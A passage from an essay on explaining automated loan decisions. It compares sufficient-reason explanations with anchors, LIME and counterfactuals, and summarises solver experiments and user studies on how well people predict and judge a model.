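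All this supports rigor, but not sufficient reasons in particular, because solvers can prove contrastive explanations too. In the 2026 experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, finding a sufficient reason for a tree ensemble took 1.5 seconds on average, and finding a contrastive explanation took 0.8. If anything, sufficient reasons depend more on proof, because running the model once confirms that a counterfactual works, but sampling cannot rule out an exception to a sufficient reason unless the samples cover every matching instance.

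Requiring proof also limits which models a lender can use. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* argues that theoretically hard problems are often manageable in practice, since modern solvers routinely handle logical formulas with millions of variables. But the neural networks in Ignatiev and colleagues' experiments had at most 1,121 adjustable numbers, and Marques-Silva accepts that scale remains a problem for neural networks.

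### Experiments on predicting a model

Most experiments with people use anchors rather than exact sufficient reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students saw ten of a model's predictions, then one explanation, then a second. Before and after each explanation, they predicted the model's output for ten new people, and they could answer "I don't know". The explanations were either anchors or LIME explanations, which give each feature a weight.

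| Explanations seen | Cases answered (income / recidivism) | Answers that were right (income / recidivism) | Seconds per answer (income / recidivism) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80% / 64% | 55% / 83% | 30 / 36 |
| one from LIME | 89% / 55% | 68% / 98% | 29 / 25 |
| one anchor | 43% / 25% | 100% / 98% | 13 / 14 |
| two from LIME | 79% / 63% | 90% / 73% | 38 / 24 |
| two anchors | 62% / 45% | 87% / 96% | 11 / 19 |

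Anchors made people faster and usually more accurate when they chose to answer, but people answered fewer questions. Of the 26 participants, 21 preferred anchors. After seeing one anchor, they answered correctly in roughly 43% of all the income cases, about the same as with no explanation and well below the 61% with LIME. The main benefit was that people knew when they could not predict the classifier's decision. That could matter to a refused applicant, who might otherwise read too much into an explanation.

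Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object that letting people skip questions favors rules that apply to few cases. They also note that the earlier test did not balance the model's right and wrong predictions, so participants could do well by guessing the true answer. Their experiment corrected both problems and collected 2,166 responses from 32 students. One method they tested showed a series of small changes leading to a different decision, so the experiment also compared anchors with a type of counterfactual.

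| Method | Change in accuracy on income data (percentage points) | Change in accuracy on film reviews (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Path to a counterfactual | +5.3 | −1.9 |
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 |

Only LIME's improvement on the income data was statistically significant. The margins of error were at least about nine points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from either of the other two. One film review shows a limit of anchors. The model rated it positive, with the word "bittersweet" as the anchor. When the researchers replaced that word and two others, the anchor no longer applied, so participants could not use it to predict that the rating would become negative.

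*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) showed 438 people one of six types of display explaining a loan decision model that favored men. Comprehension scores were lowest with anchors, at 23.0, and highest with LIME, at 41.2. This is partly because several questions asked how features pushed the decision, which LIME shows directly but people must infer from anchors. People who saw anchors also perceived less bias than people who saw LIME (11.9 against 14.2). Perceived bias was lowest, at 10.5, with a display of how the model's output would change if one feature changed. Individual applicants are therefore unlikely to detect bias as a regulator would, whichever kind of explanation they get.

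None of these experiments asked people to judge whether a refusal was justified, which is where the case for sufficient reasons should be strongest.

### Length, impossible cases and advice

Sufficient reasons are long, which is an obvious objection to them, but contrastive explanations can be just as long when they guarantee the new decision. Ignatiev and colleagues found that sufficient reasons contained 9.0 features on average for tree ensembles and 19.7 for neural networks. Contrastive explanations contained about two, but they left out everything that has to stay the same. When Ignatiev and colleagues added the features needed to guarantee the new decision, the averages rose to 10.2 and 22.6. A fair comparison is between explanations that both guarantee a decision, or that are both short and guarantee little.

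A lender could shorten its reasons by allowing exceptions, but it would then be harder to hold the lender to them. Suppose it refuses 11 of the 12 possible loan applicants with a flawed history and says that it refuses at least 90% of such people. One approved applicant would not disprove that claim, so a critic would need data on many decisions.

Guarantees can also be longer than necessary because they cover people who could not exist. Gorji and Rubin describe a company that invites a student to an interview because the student took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic. Probability is a prerequisite for artificial intelligence, so the explanation doesn't need to mention it, though the guarantee still holds if it does.

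The most practical objection is that people can't learn from a sufficient reason how to get approved. An applicant who hears that low income was enough for a refusal might get a raise and be refused again. But they do learn that while their income stays low, neither a permanent job nor a clean credit history will get them approved. An applicant about to spend a year repairing their credit record would want to know that, and someone who can't raise their income would know to try a different lender.
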